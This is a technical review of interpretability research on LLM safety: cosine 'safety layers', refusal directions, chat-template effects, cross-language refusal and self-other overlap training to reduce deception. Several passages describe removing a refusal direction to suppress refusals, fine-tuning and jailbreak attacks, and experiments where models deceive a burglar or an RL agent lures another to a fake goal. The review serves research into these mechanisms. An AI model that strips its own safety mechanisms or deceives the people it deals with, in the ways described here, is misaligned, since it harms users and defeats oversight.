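In the earlier decomposition of an activation into a common mean m and a deviation x, let c₁ be the average cosine between the deviations in normal–normal pairs, and c₂ the average in normal–malicious pairs. The gap between the raw curves is then

gap = (c₁ − c₂) · |x|² / (|m|² + |x|²).

The fraction can't exceed 1, so a common mean raises both curves and narrows the gap between them. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, there is no gap at all. A constant template therefore can't explain why the curves part. But the fraction can change from layer to layer, and the gap then changes even if the relation between the two kinds of request stays the same. Here are the results for c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.2 and |x| = 3:

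| Length of the common mean | Normal–normal cosine | Normal–malicious cosine | Gap | Gap in angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.025 | 4.4° |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.060 | 7.0° |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 11.7° |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 18.5° |

If the common mean shrinks from 10 to 3 over a few layers, the cosine gap grows sixfold, and the plot looks as if safety processing begins there. Measuring the gap in angles instead reduces the effect, but the gap still more than doubles.

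A template makes some distortion of this kind unavoidable. The deviations start at zero and grow as attention brings in information from the question, so the fraction has to rise from zero in the early layers. In later layers it can rise or fall. In GPT-2, the earlier-mentioned fall in |x|/|m| from about 0.8 to 0.3 would shrink the gap to about a fifth of its size if c₁ and c₂ stayed constant. The layers where the raw curves diverge and level off are therefore poor evidence of where a model begins and finishes separating the requests.

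### Harm, wording and choice of dataset

A gap that remains after centering would show that last-token activations differ between the harmful and harmless prompts, but harm might not be the cause. The two sets could also differ in length, subject, register or the share of prompts that are questions.

The replications don't remove this confound. Li and colleagues drew all nine new harmful samples from one collection, PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, and compared each with the same 100 ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues took their normal prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training assistants, and their malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. They argue that normal and malicious prompts differ far more than normal prompts with different meanings do. But both prompts in a normal–normal pair come from Alpaca, so the comparison doesn't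 show how much prompts from two different harmless datasets would differ.

Their results on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, suggest that wording or subject matter contributes. They trained probes to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 benign ones, then applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. The probes tended to classify these prompts as malicious, and the result held with 1,000 prompts per class. In all three models, the over-refusal prompts also had higher cosines with malicious prompts than ordinary prompts did.

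The last token may reflect a coming refusal, whatever triggers it. That explanation fits Llama 3 8B, which refused 65.2% of a hard subset of OR-Bench, better than Mistral-7B, which refused only 14.5%. Unless the 100 prompts happened to be among the few that Mistral refuses, their resemblance to malicious prompts probably comes from alarming words or sensitive subjects.

The middle layers may also be where last-token activations reorganize for many tasks, with or without harmful content. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) ran five models on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. IsoScore rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply at one middle-to-late layer, for example between layers 16 and 17 in Llama 3.1 8B. At the same point, the activations began to cluster by correct answer. On one set of science questions, decoding the answer directly from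 the intermediate activation was 47% accurate before the drop and 89% after.

This result shows that groups of prompts can separate abruptly partway through a model even when none of them is harmful. It doesn't show that the common mean shrinks there, because IsoScore ignores the mean. Two harmless groups, such as cooking questions and programming questions, would be a useful null baseline for the safety-layer curves. If their curves separate in the same layers, the separation isn't specific to safety.

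### Scaling the layers

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) shows that cosine similarity, a common measure of a layer's relevance, poorly predicts how much removing the layer reduces performance. The scaling experiment in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* intervenes on the layers, so it is better evidence about their function than the cosine curves are.

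The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate band of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 over-refusal questions (such as how to kill a Python process) the model rejected. They repeated the count as they widened the band one layer at a time. They assumed that, with a constant above 1, adding a safety layer increases refusals and adding any other layer weakens the effect, so the count should peak at the edge of the safety layers. With a constant below 1, the count should reach its minimum there instead.

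A common mean cannot distort a count of refusals. But the 731 questions are all harmless, so the experiment tests whether a layer influences refusal, not whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Scaling a layer also changes everything else it computes.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce this part of the claim. The original code for judging refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 as the judge. It agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their refusal count differed from the published one even for the unmodified Llama 2, so scaling can't explain the mismatch. The two studies must have differed in something else, possibly the system prompt or the way they judged responses.

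They then tried two new sets of 731 questions from OR-Bench. Across the question sets, refusals peaked when the band ended at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. In Phi-3, the edge was at about the last layer with the original questions, and there was no clear minimum with the new ones.

This is good evidence against a sharply bounded band that stays the same across datasets, but weaker evidence against a special role for the middle layers in general, because the lower edge stayed fixed at the position the cosine curves had suggested.

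### Freezing the layers

The freezing experiment tests the practical proposal most directly. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning preserved much more of the model's safety than updating every layer, while maintaining performance and using less computation. This result could hold even if the cosine curves were uninformative. But freezing any layers limits how far fine-tuning can change the model, so the result singles out these layers only if freezing them preserves more safety than freezing an equally large band elsewhere.

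Freezing parameters other than a contiguous band of layers can also preserve safety during fine-tuning. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, locate safety in individual neurons and report that freezing 7.5% of a model's components preserved it. The benefit of freezing is disputed, because Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which freezing safety-related weights did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

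In their main experiment, they tested whether three other methods select the same safety-related weights or neurons when the harmful data change. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of components selected all ten times by the number selected at least once. This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings, and it dropped substantially after they removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region.

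Their measure is very strict. If each of the ten datasets recovered a random 90% of one true region and nothing else, the score would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would score almost zero, while one method that selected 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B scored 0.29. The results are therefore consistent with a substantial set of shared weights, plus others that vary with the dataset. They are also only indirect evidence about safety layers, since different weights in the same layers could matter for different requests.

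The overlap clearly depended on the source of the data. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and the tenth from another. For the neuron-level method in Llama 3 8B, adding the last dataset reduced the overlap by 3.3% if it came from the shared collection and by 23.7% if it came from the other one. The cosine curves could also depend on the source, and nine harmful samples from a single collection would not reveal this.

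Zhang and colleagues intervene differently, using cosine directly in training. Their baseline method pushes a model's activations for malicious prompts away from their original values, which also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. To limit this, they give less weight to malicious prompts whose activations have a high cosine with the average over-refusal activation. The weights are proportional to e^(−cos/T), where T is a setting, and sum to 1 within each training batch.

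In Mistral-7B, the best setting was T = 4. Weighting reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 50.0% to 30.4%, but the success rate of one set of jailbreak attacks rose from 4.2% to 9.6%. These results don't show that the cosine measures overlap. If the cosines in a batch ranged from 0.8 to 1, the weights at T = 4 would differ by only about 5%. The weights also already sum to 1, yet the published formula divides the loss by the number of prompts in the batch again. With batches of four, this makes the loss about four times weaker, which could explain both the fewer refusals and the more successful attacks.

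### A reanalysis that would settle the question

A better test would first subtract the mean activation of separate prompts in the same template, then plot the centered cosine curves alongside the length of that mean at each layer. If the centered curves diverge at the same layer as the raw ones, a changing common mean doesn't explain where the raw curves diverge.

The prompts should also match in length, format and vocabulary, with harm as the main difference. For example, a test could pair "How do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I kill my neighbor's python?" A gap that appears only with unmatched datasets would probably come from differences in wording or subject matter.

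Researchers should then run the same prompts, in the same wrapper, through the base model that the chat model was trained from. This comparison also needs centered curves, because the two models' common means may differ in length. In the worked example, identical content could give a raw gap of 0.025 in the base model and 0.15 in the chat model. If the centered gap is equally large in both, the base model already separated harmful from harmless requests before safety training, and that training may only have linked the distinction to refusal. If the gap appears only in the chat model, researchers could test whether the layers where it opens also govern the model's behavior by scaling and freezing them, with equally large bands of layers elsewhere as controls.

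## Refusal directions and the choice of token position

A refusal direction is a difference of means, so a constant template cannot distort it in the way it distorts the cosine curves for safety layers. Arditi and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, when they reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. An early post on this work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, gives the basic construction:

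1. Run the model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. At every layer, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one.

The full method repeats the subtraction at each template token after the instruction. Llama 3's template has five such tokens: the marker that ends the user's turn, the three tokens of the assistant header and a double line break. With 32 layers, there are 160 candidate directions, and researchers keep the one that works best on a separate set of prompts. The best of 160 scores partly reflects luck, so researchers need a third set of prompts to measure how well the chosen direction works.

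### What the subtraction leaves

Suppose the average activation in each group is the sum of four parts: an offset t from the template, a part d for the topics and wording of the dataset, a part g for the model's recognition of harm, and a part q for its preparation to refuse. With the subscript 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, the refusal direction is

r = (d₁ − d₀) + (g₁ − g₀) + (q₁ − q₀).

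Only t cancels. The dataset part is probably not small, because Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from three collections of malicious requests and their harmless ones from Alpaca, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026).

The main evidence linking r to refusal comes from interventions. In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals. A common mean can't produce these effects, so r must contain something that controls refusal. But r may also contain a lot of information about topic and wording, so an activation that extends far along r doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the prompt as harmful.

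### Five places to read an activation

Each token can draw only on the text before it, so the choice of token determines what a direction can represent:

| Position | Text it can draw on | Scaffolding it carries | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last content token | System prompt and instruction | Template text before the instruction | The final word or punctuation mark may differ between datasets |
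| Template token after the instruction | The same, plus any template tokens in between | Its own fixed marker and all earlier template text | Attention may have carried only part of the signal there |
| Last token of the prompt | The whole prompt | The whole template | It may reflect the coming response more than the request |
| Average over the content | A different stretch of text for each token | Template text before the instruction | Topic and vocabulary weigh heavily, and early tokens precede the harmful part |
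| Average over the response | The prompt and the model's own output | The whole template, plus stock phrases | It may only separate the wording of refusals from that of answers |

Averaging over the content also weakens the signal. If the harmful word is the tenth of twelve tokens, only the last three activations can reflect it, so the average over all twelve shifts a quarter as far as the average over those three. If the average includes the first token of the whole prompt, a massive activation there can outweigh all the other activations.

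A model may represent harm and refusal most strongly at different tokens. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Their interventions indicated that the two directions are separable, and that a model can still register a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse. A direction extracted at the end of the template is therefore a questionable measure of whether a model recognizes harm.

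An experiment can separate harm from refusal without relying on position. It needs equal numbers of four kinds of prompt: harmful ones that the model refuses (HR), harmful ones that it answers (HA), benign ones that it refuses (BR) and benign ones that it answers (BA). Writing each label for that group's average activation, the two directions are

harm = (HR + HA − BR − BA) / 2

refusal = (HR + BR − HA − BA) / 2.

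In the second direction, harmful and benign prompts are equally common on both sides, so a constant contribution from harm cancels. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts into these four groups to test their interventions, but they identified features associated with refusal by comparing only refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. Those features could therefore respond to harm, refusal or both.

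The best position also varies between models and between uses of the direction. Joad and colleagues chose positions and layers using separate validation prompts. They used the second-to-last token in Gemma 2 9B and the last token in an early Qwen chat model. In Llama 3 8B, they used the second-to-last token to add a refusal direction and the end-of-turn marker to remove one. Ivanova used the fourth token from the end in Qwen2.5-14B, which is a line break in that model's template. Such searches are reasonable, but two directions are hard to compare when each comes from the position that worked best for it. Reporting results at every position would show how much they depend on the choice.

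### Safety information in the template tokens

Template tokens are the same in every prompt, so a researcher might want to discard them. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) took a similar precaution when it looked for the attention heads responsible for safe behavior. It tested models on harmful questions with no template or system prompt, and again with a plain "Query" label that was the same for every model. The aim was to measure the model's own safety without outside help and to exclude information that the model had learned to associate with its template.

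The model's safety may depend in large part on that information. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that when a chat model processes a harmful request, its attention tends to shift from the instruction to the template that follows. They conclude that safety decisions in many chat models depend too heavily on the information about the request held in those few template tokens. They consider this a weakness because an attack that disturbs this information can change the decision, and they report promising results from making safety mechanisms less dependent on the template. Measurements taken without the template may therefore leave out the mechanism under study.

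Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the assistant header in the middle of a response, as if a new assistant turn were starting, and trained linear probes on the header's activations to detect whether the response so far was harmful. The training data were 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. Across many model families, accuracy on held-out conversations exceeded 99.5% and was consistently higher than for probes on the last generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the word "assistant" in the header often worked best, sometimes better than probes on the header's final token, and probes on an inserted line break worked much worse. The choice of template token therefore affects probe accuracy, even though all of these tokens can attend to the same response.

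The accuracy figure could partly reflect differences between datasets. The conversations came from WildChat and WildJailbreak, and if most of the harmful ones came from one of them, a probe could score well by recognizing that dataset's style. The header's advantage doesn't rule this out, because a token that carries information about harm can also carry information about style. The probes also detected nearly all harmful responses to requests from four other datasets and rarely flagged answers to ordinary benchmark questions. But a single, deliberately misaligned GPT model wrote all of those harmful responses, while the models under test wrote the benign answers. Harmless responses of similar length from the same GPT model would be a better control.

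A second experiment in *Any-Depth Alignment* avoids this problem because it uses no probe. Without the header, most models continued a harmful response that had already begun. When the header was inserted and the model continued from there, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the header activates safety behavior, regardless of what the probes detect.

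Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also report that activations for harmful and benign conversations overlap immediately after the prompt, where researchers usually compute refusal directions. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of one layer's activations. Groups that overlap on such a map may still be easy to separate in the original 4,096 dimensions, so this result is much weaker than the probe results.

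### When only one side has a template

Template tokens can hold real information and still ruin a comparison, if one side has them and the other doesn't. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, shows this with behavior alone. The study gave ten questions about the model itself to eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, with and without the chat template, and to the base models they came from. Another language model then judged whether each response contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim of feelings or experience:

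| Responses containing | Base model, no template | Chat model, no template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Chat models without their template claimed experiences almost three times as often as base models. Researchers usually compare a base model on plain text with a chat model in its template, which would suggest that chat training makes models less likely to claim experiences. For disclaimers, the template accounts for 17 of the 41 percentage points between the first and last columns.

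Without a template, a question is text to continue, and some continuations resemble fiction or poetry, in which an invented speaker can have feelings. This may be a simpler explanation than a hidden voice that the template suppresses. The study has no results for base models with the template, so it's unclear whether the template would affect an untuned model in the same way.

Maczan also computed a disclaimer direction in three of the chat models. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B without the template raised disclaimers from 33% to 53%, about the same as with the template (52%). A random direction of equal length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10. Interventions therefore need a null baseline just as cosines do, preferably one built from many random directions.

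Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measures the same mismatch inside the model. Researchers sometimes subtract a base model's activations from the chat model's to find out what safety training changed. Nakamura did this at the last prompt token for three pairs of models and 200 harmful requests, then counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the total squared length of the differences. A small number would suggest that training changed something simple.

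| Model | Template for the chat model only | Template for both models | Template for both, after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

Giving both models the template cuts the count by a factor of two to four, so formatting accounted for much of the apparent complexity. The corrected counts are low mainly because all 200 differences share a large offset. Centering removes this offset, but the centered counts may still be too low because 200 prompts can produce at most 199 directions.

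Low counts aren't specific to safety, either. Unrelated contrasts, such as English versus French, gave counts only about two to three times those for safety requests with the template on both sides.

Nakamura then compared the leading direction of these differences with the chat model's refusal direction. The average cosine was between 0.18 and 0.39, whether or not the base model had the template. After Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, the average cosine rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Nakamura concludes that this second subtraction recovers the refusal direction.

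Much of the agreement follows from the arithmetic. Let r_chat be the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones in the chat model, and r_base the same difference in the base model. The second subtraction produces vectors whose average is exactly r_chat − r_base. If this average dominates the leading direction, Nakamura is comparing r_chat with a vector that contains r_chat. When r_chat and r_base are equally long and have a cosine of c, the result is

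cos(r_chat, r_chat − r_base) = √((1 − c) / 2).

Two unrelated directions (c = 0) would give 0.71, and c = 0.5 would give Qwen's 0.50. The cosines are therefore weak evidence that two methods have found the same thing. Qwen's lower value may mean that its base model already separated the two sets of prompts in a similar way before safety training.

The difference r_chat − r_base is still worth computing because, unlike the ordinary refusal direction, it removes any contribution from topic and wording that is equal in both models.

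Nakamura's interventions also show that a direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction can poorly predict the effect of intervening on it. In Gemma, the leading direction from the template-matched comparison had an average cosine of only 0.39 with the refusal direction, yet intervening on it changed refusals drastically. Intervening on random directions barely changed them. In Llama, intervening on the second-largest direction had almost no effect.

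### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline harmful requests, but also ones that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. Joad and colleagues built 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, each from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, and compared them. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. The researchers conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

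Unrelated categories would give a cosine of about 0.5 here. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of benign prompts, and a shared average alone can produce such a cosine. If the averages for two refusal categories and the benign pool are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine of its 60° angles is 0.5. The eleventh direction, for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, was computed with other benign prompts, so its cosines lack this contribution.

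Sampling noise, by contrast, lowers the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. If the true difference between two group averages is half as long as a typical prompt's deviation from its own group's average, two estimates of it from separate sets of 32 prompts per group have an expected cosine of about 0.8. In that case, the benchmark for calling two directions the same is about 0.8 rather than 1.

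The interventions suggest that the directions share a component. Adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more harmful requests and more benign ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The refusals differed in style, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. The geometry is also compatible with a shared component. If every direction had a cosine of 0.7 with one refusal axis and was otherwise unrelated to the rest, pairs would have a cosine of 0.7², or 0.49. But one shared axis doesn't explain everything, because removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues similarly propose a shared core of refusal features and others specific to a style or subject.

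### Refusal directions across languages

In 2025, Wang and colleagues translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages. According to Ivanova, they found that refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages, and that a direction from any language in which a model reliably refuses also worked in the others.

The transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the parallel directions are. The same prompts were translated into every language, so the harmful and harmless groups differ in subject matter in the same way in each. A model that represents meaning similarly across languages would give parallel directions for any such contrast, even recipes versus programming questions.

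Ivanova extended the test to three languages with little training data, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The last column below gives the silhouette score, which is near 1 if the harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters and near 0 if they overlap:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Answered after adding the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
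| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.01 at layer 30, the layer Ivanova used for English.

This doesn't mean that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. It refuses only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir, so the refusal part of the difference, q₁ − q₀, is probably close to zero. The rest is mostly topic, wording and noise, and machine translation may also have blurred the harmful content. The interventions support this reading. Adding the English direction more than halved the share of harmful requests that the model answered in Bashkir, so the mechanism works there once something activates it. Removing the Bashkir direction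 lowered that share from 88% to 72%, whereas removing a refusal direction should raise it.

Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction is closest to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and suggests that the model encodes the signal at a different depth. This suggestion needs a null baseline, because the highest of 240 cosines (five positions in each of 48 layers) will be well above zero by chance. With an effective dimension of 20, as in the earlier example, the highest of just 20 independent cosines between unrelated directions would average about 0.41.

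Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect in any language is too strong. The Tajik direction was also nearly at right angles to the English one, but intervening on it raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Near-zero cosines at one layer did not predict this effect. All these results come from a single model.

### Harmfulness scores in an untrained model

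If a refusal or harmfulness direction mostly reflects wording, it should work almost as well in an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace tested this on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Their report is exploratory, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing, but they have released their code and data.

At each of 39 checkpoints, one study computed directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, from 1,000 harmful prompts per kind and harmless prompts from Alpaca. The paper specifies layer 15 but no token position. The study measured how well each direction separated new harmful prompts from new harmless ones drawn from the same sources. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the first checkpoint, when the weights were still random or nearly so, and stayed close to the maximum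 throughout training.

Like the randomized BERT described earlier, the untrained model preserves information about its input words. Its attention weights are nearly equal, so an activation late in the prompt contains roughly an average of the vectors for the words before it. That average depends on how often each word appears, so a difference of means can pick up the vocabulary that separates the two datasets.

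Maruyama and Pace then changed the test prompts while keeping the same directions:

| Test prompts | AUROC at the earliest checkpoints |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts rewritten with different vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts against copies with the harmful content replaced | 0.5 to 0.7 |

In the last test, both groups had the same sentence structure, and the untrained model scored close to chance. Paraphrasing the harmless copies as well changed their structure, and scores early in training rose again. The fully trained model still scored high on the rewritten prompts, so wording doesn't explain all of its performance. Scores for a direction separating true from false statements also started well below 0.9, so whether an untrained model scores high depends on the dataset.

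The untrained model also complicates the comparison of refusal types. Even at the first checkpoint, the directions for violence, financial crime and drugs resembled one another, while the direction for privacy differed from them. Joad and colleagues examined whether prompt topics explain the groups they found in Gemma. An untrained copy of the model would be a useful further baseline.

As another control, Maruyama and Pace assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random and repeated the procedure 20 times. AUROC averaged 0.51, but at later checkpoints it was far above or below 0.5 in individual runs. This happens because some of the high-variance directions that dominate a random difference of means also separate the two datasets. A single run with shuffled labels is therefore a poor baseline.

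Steering distinguished the checkpoints much better than AUROC did. When Maruyama and Pace added the directions to the final chat model, those from the first checkpoints produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from after chat training changed it strongly. The test puts the early directions at a disadvantage, because later training reorganized the activations, so a direction from the first checkpoint may no longer correspond to anything in the final model. Even so, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 did not reliably affect refusal.

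## Self-other overlap as a measure of honesty

The refusal studies compare activations to find out what a model already represents. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model so that two sets of its activations become more alike. The paper defines self-other overlap as the extent to which a model's internal representations are similar when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts.

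The idea of self-other overlap comes from neuroscience. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between self and other in a brain region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in their responses to pain and are more likely to deceive. Carauleanu and colleagues hope that reducing the distinction a model draws between itself and others will make it harder for the model to deceive them.

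### The training prompts and the loss

The training data are pairs of unfinished prompts, such as this one with an example item filled in:

| Subject | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The model | You have the goal of stealing the laptop. If you needed to suggest one room to yourself |
| Bob | Bob has the goal of stealing the laptop. If you needed to suggest one room to Bob |

Only three of the 17 words differ. The researchers run both prompts through the model and record the output of the attention block at one layer, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The loss is the mean squared error between the two outputs. The researchers used layer 19 in Mistral-7B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys-78B. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the loss, which has no term for honesty.

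In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model's answer counts as deceptive if it recommends the other room. The researchers trained each model five times and tested every trained version on 250 examples with new objects and rooms. Adding an honesty request to the original models' prompts made almost no difference.

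They also computed a separate "latent" measure, which averages the squared error over many layers. It uses 52 new pairs of prompts worded like the test scenario. The latent errors in this table come from the models' feed-forward blocks:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Latent error before | Latent error after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 0.107 | 0.078 | −27% |
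| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0.593 | 0.315 | −47% |

When the error in Gemma did not change, Carauleanu and colleagues computed it over the attention blocks instead, where it fell 30%, from 11 to 7.67.

Gemma's result shows that deception can fall sharply without any drop in the average feed-forward error. Overlap may still have played a role, because the training targeted an attention block and the change may have stayed mostly in attention. But the attention figure is weak support for this, because the researchers turned to it after the planned measure had failed and give no attention figures for the other two models. The attention average also includes the layer that the training targeted, so some decrease was likely.

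An earlier workshop version of the work also suggests that overlap and honesty are only loosely linked. In that version, Carauleanu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to give similar output probabilities, rather than similar activations, for the two prompts. The latent error fell by 56%, from 0.107 to 0.048, about twice the percentage drop in the later version. Deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, but this final rate was nearly the same as in the later version. The comparison is rough because the starting rates of deception differ by more than 20 percentage points for the same model and scenario. Only the later paper mentions using chat templates, which might explain part of that gap.

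### What lowers the squared error

The common mean cancels in squared error, but shared wording still makes the error small from the start. The template markers before "You" or "Bob" have identical activations in both prompts, so they add nothing to the error, and the remaining tokens are mostly the same words in the same order. If the error is an average over all tokens, a longer template would lower it without changing how the model represents itself.

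An error of 0.107 is therefore hard to interpret without a null baseline. If matched prompts about Alice and Bob had an error of 0.09, most of the 0.107 would come from changing who the prompt is about, and only 0.017 would be specific to the contrast between the model and someone else. If training also reduced the Alice–Bob error by 27%, it would have made the activations for such prompts more alike in general.

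The prompts also differ in how many characters they mention. The prompt about Bob mentions two instead of one, because it still asks what "you" would suggest. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B represents the entity under discussion and the previous entity in largely separate directions, so part of the self-other error could reflect the presence of a second character. The paper also tested conversations in which the user and the assistant described themselves. The results matched those for hypothetical characters, so in that test, at least, the model had no special representation for information about itself.

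Squared error also depends on the length of the activations. For two activations of equal length r,

|a − b|² = 2r²(1 − cos(a, b)).

Two activations of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 5. Raising the cosine to 0.936 lowers the squared distance to 3.2, a 36% reduction. Multiplying both activations by 0.8 gives the same reduction but leaves the cosine at 0.9. Shrinking all activations by 15% would produce the whole drop in Mistral's latent error, as would shrinking them by 27% for CalmeRys and by 16% for Gemma's attention blocks.

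The training method could plausibly cause shrinkage. An attention block's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, passed through one more matrix. The added weights change how the model computes those vectors, and making the vectors smaller directly lowers the loss. No term in the loss prevents this, though Carauleanu and colleagues expect future experiments on language models to include one that protects capabilities. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, rose from 7.26 to 7.30 in Mistral and fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the larger models. Severe shrinkage throughout the network therefore seems unlikely, but a weaker contribution from a few layers could have little effect on such a test.

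On the project's web page, Carauleanu and colleagues describe the lower error as "genuine alignment" in how the model processes information about itself and others. To support that conclusion, they would need a measure that doesn't improve when the activations merely shrink.

Rogue dimensions can also dominate a squared error, and averaging over layers gives the most weight to layers with large activations. Suppose 45 layers each had an error of 0.1 and one had an error of 20. The average would be 0.533, close to Gemma's, and halving the error in all 45 layers would lower it by only 0.049, or 9%. That is about the same as the standard deviation of Gemma's average across training runs, which was 0.050. So although Gemma's average did not change, the activations could have become more similar in most layers.

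### Using overlap to detect a deceptive agent

The most direct test of overlap as a measure of honesty uses small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that can't tell them apart follows the blue agent. Carauleanu and colleagues trained one blue agent to lure the red agent to the fake landmark and another to go to the goal. They compared each blue agent's activations for the same scene with the red agent in view and out of sight.

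Overlap, defined as the negative squared error, was higher in the honest agent. Averaging it over at least 500 episodes distinguished the two agents every time.

This result has a simpler explanation than a representation of self and other. The deceptive agent has to react to the red agent's position, while the honest one can ignore it. A blue agent trained to guide the red one to the goal would also have to react to the red agent's position, so it might score low on overlap despite being helpful. The perfect accuracy comes from repeatedly comparing one trained agent of each kind, so it is weak evidence about other agents. The squared error could also differ just because one network has larger activations.

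### Did the models become more honest?

The drop in deceptive answers doesn't depend on the overlap measure, so problems with squared error can't undermine it. General damage to the models can't explain the drop either, because a model choosing rooms at random would give deceptive answers about half the time.

The effect also held in most variations of the burglar scenario. Across seven combinations of a new name, goal and action, the average deception rate fell from 56.7% to 12.4% in Mistral, from 98.4% to 9.9% in Gemma and from 100% to 0.75% in CalmeRys. Results were less consistent in two scenarios that differed more from the training prompts. In Treasure Hunt, the model's goal is to get a treasure for itself, and Bob asks for a hint about it. In Escape Room, the model's goal is to keep a key from others, and Bob asks where to find it.

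| Model | Treasure Hunt, before and after | Escape Room, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, workshop version | 98.4% to 57.8% | 100% to 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B, later version | 100% to 99.7% | 98.8% to 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% to 0% | 98.8% to 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 99.6% to 0% | 100% to 0.5% |

The two larger models generalized well. Mistral improved mainly in Treasure Hunt with one version of the training and mainly in Escape Room with the other, so what it learned seems to depend on details of the method.

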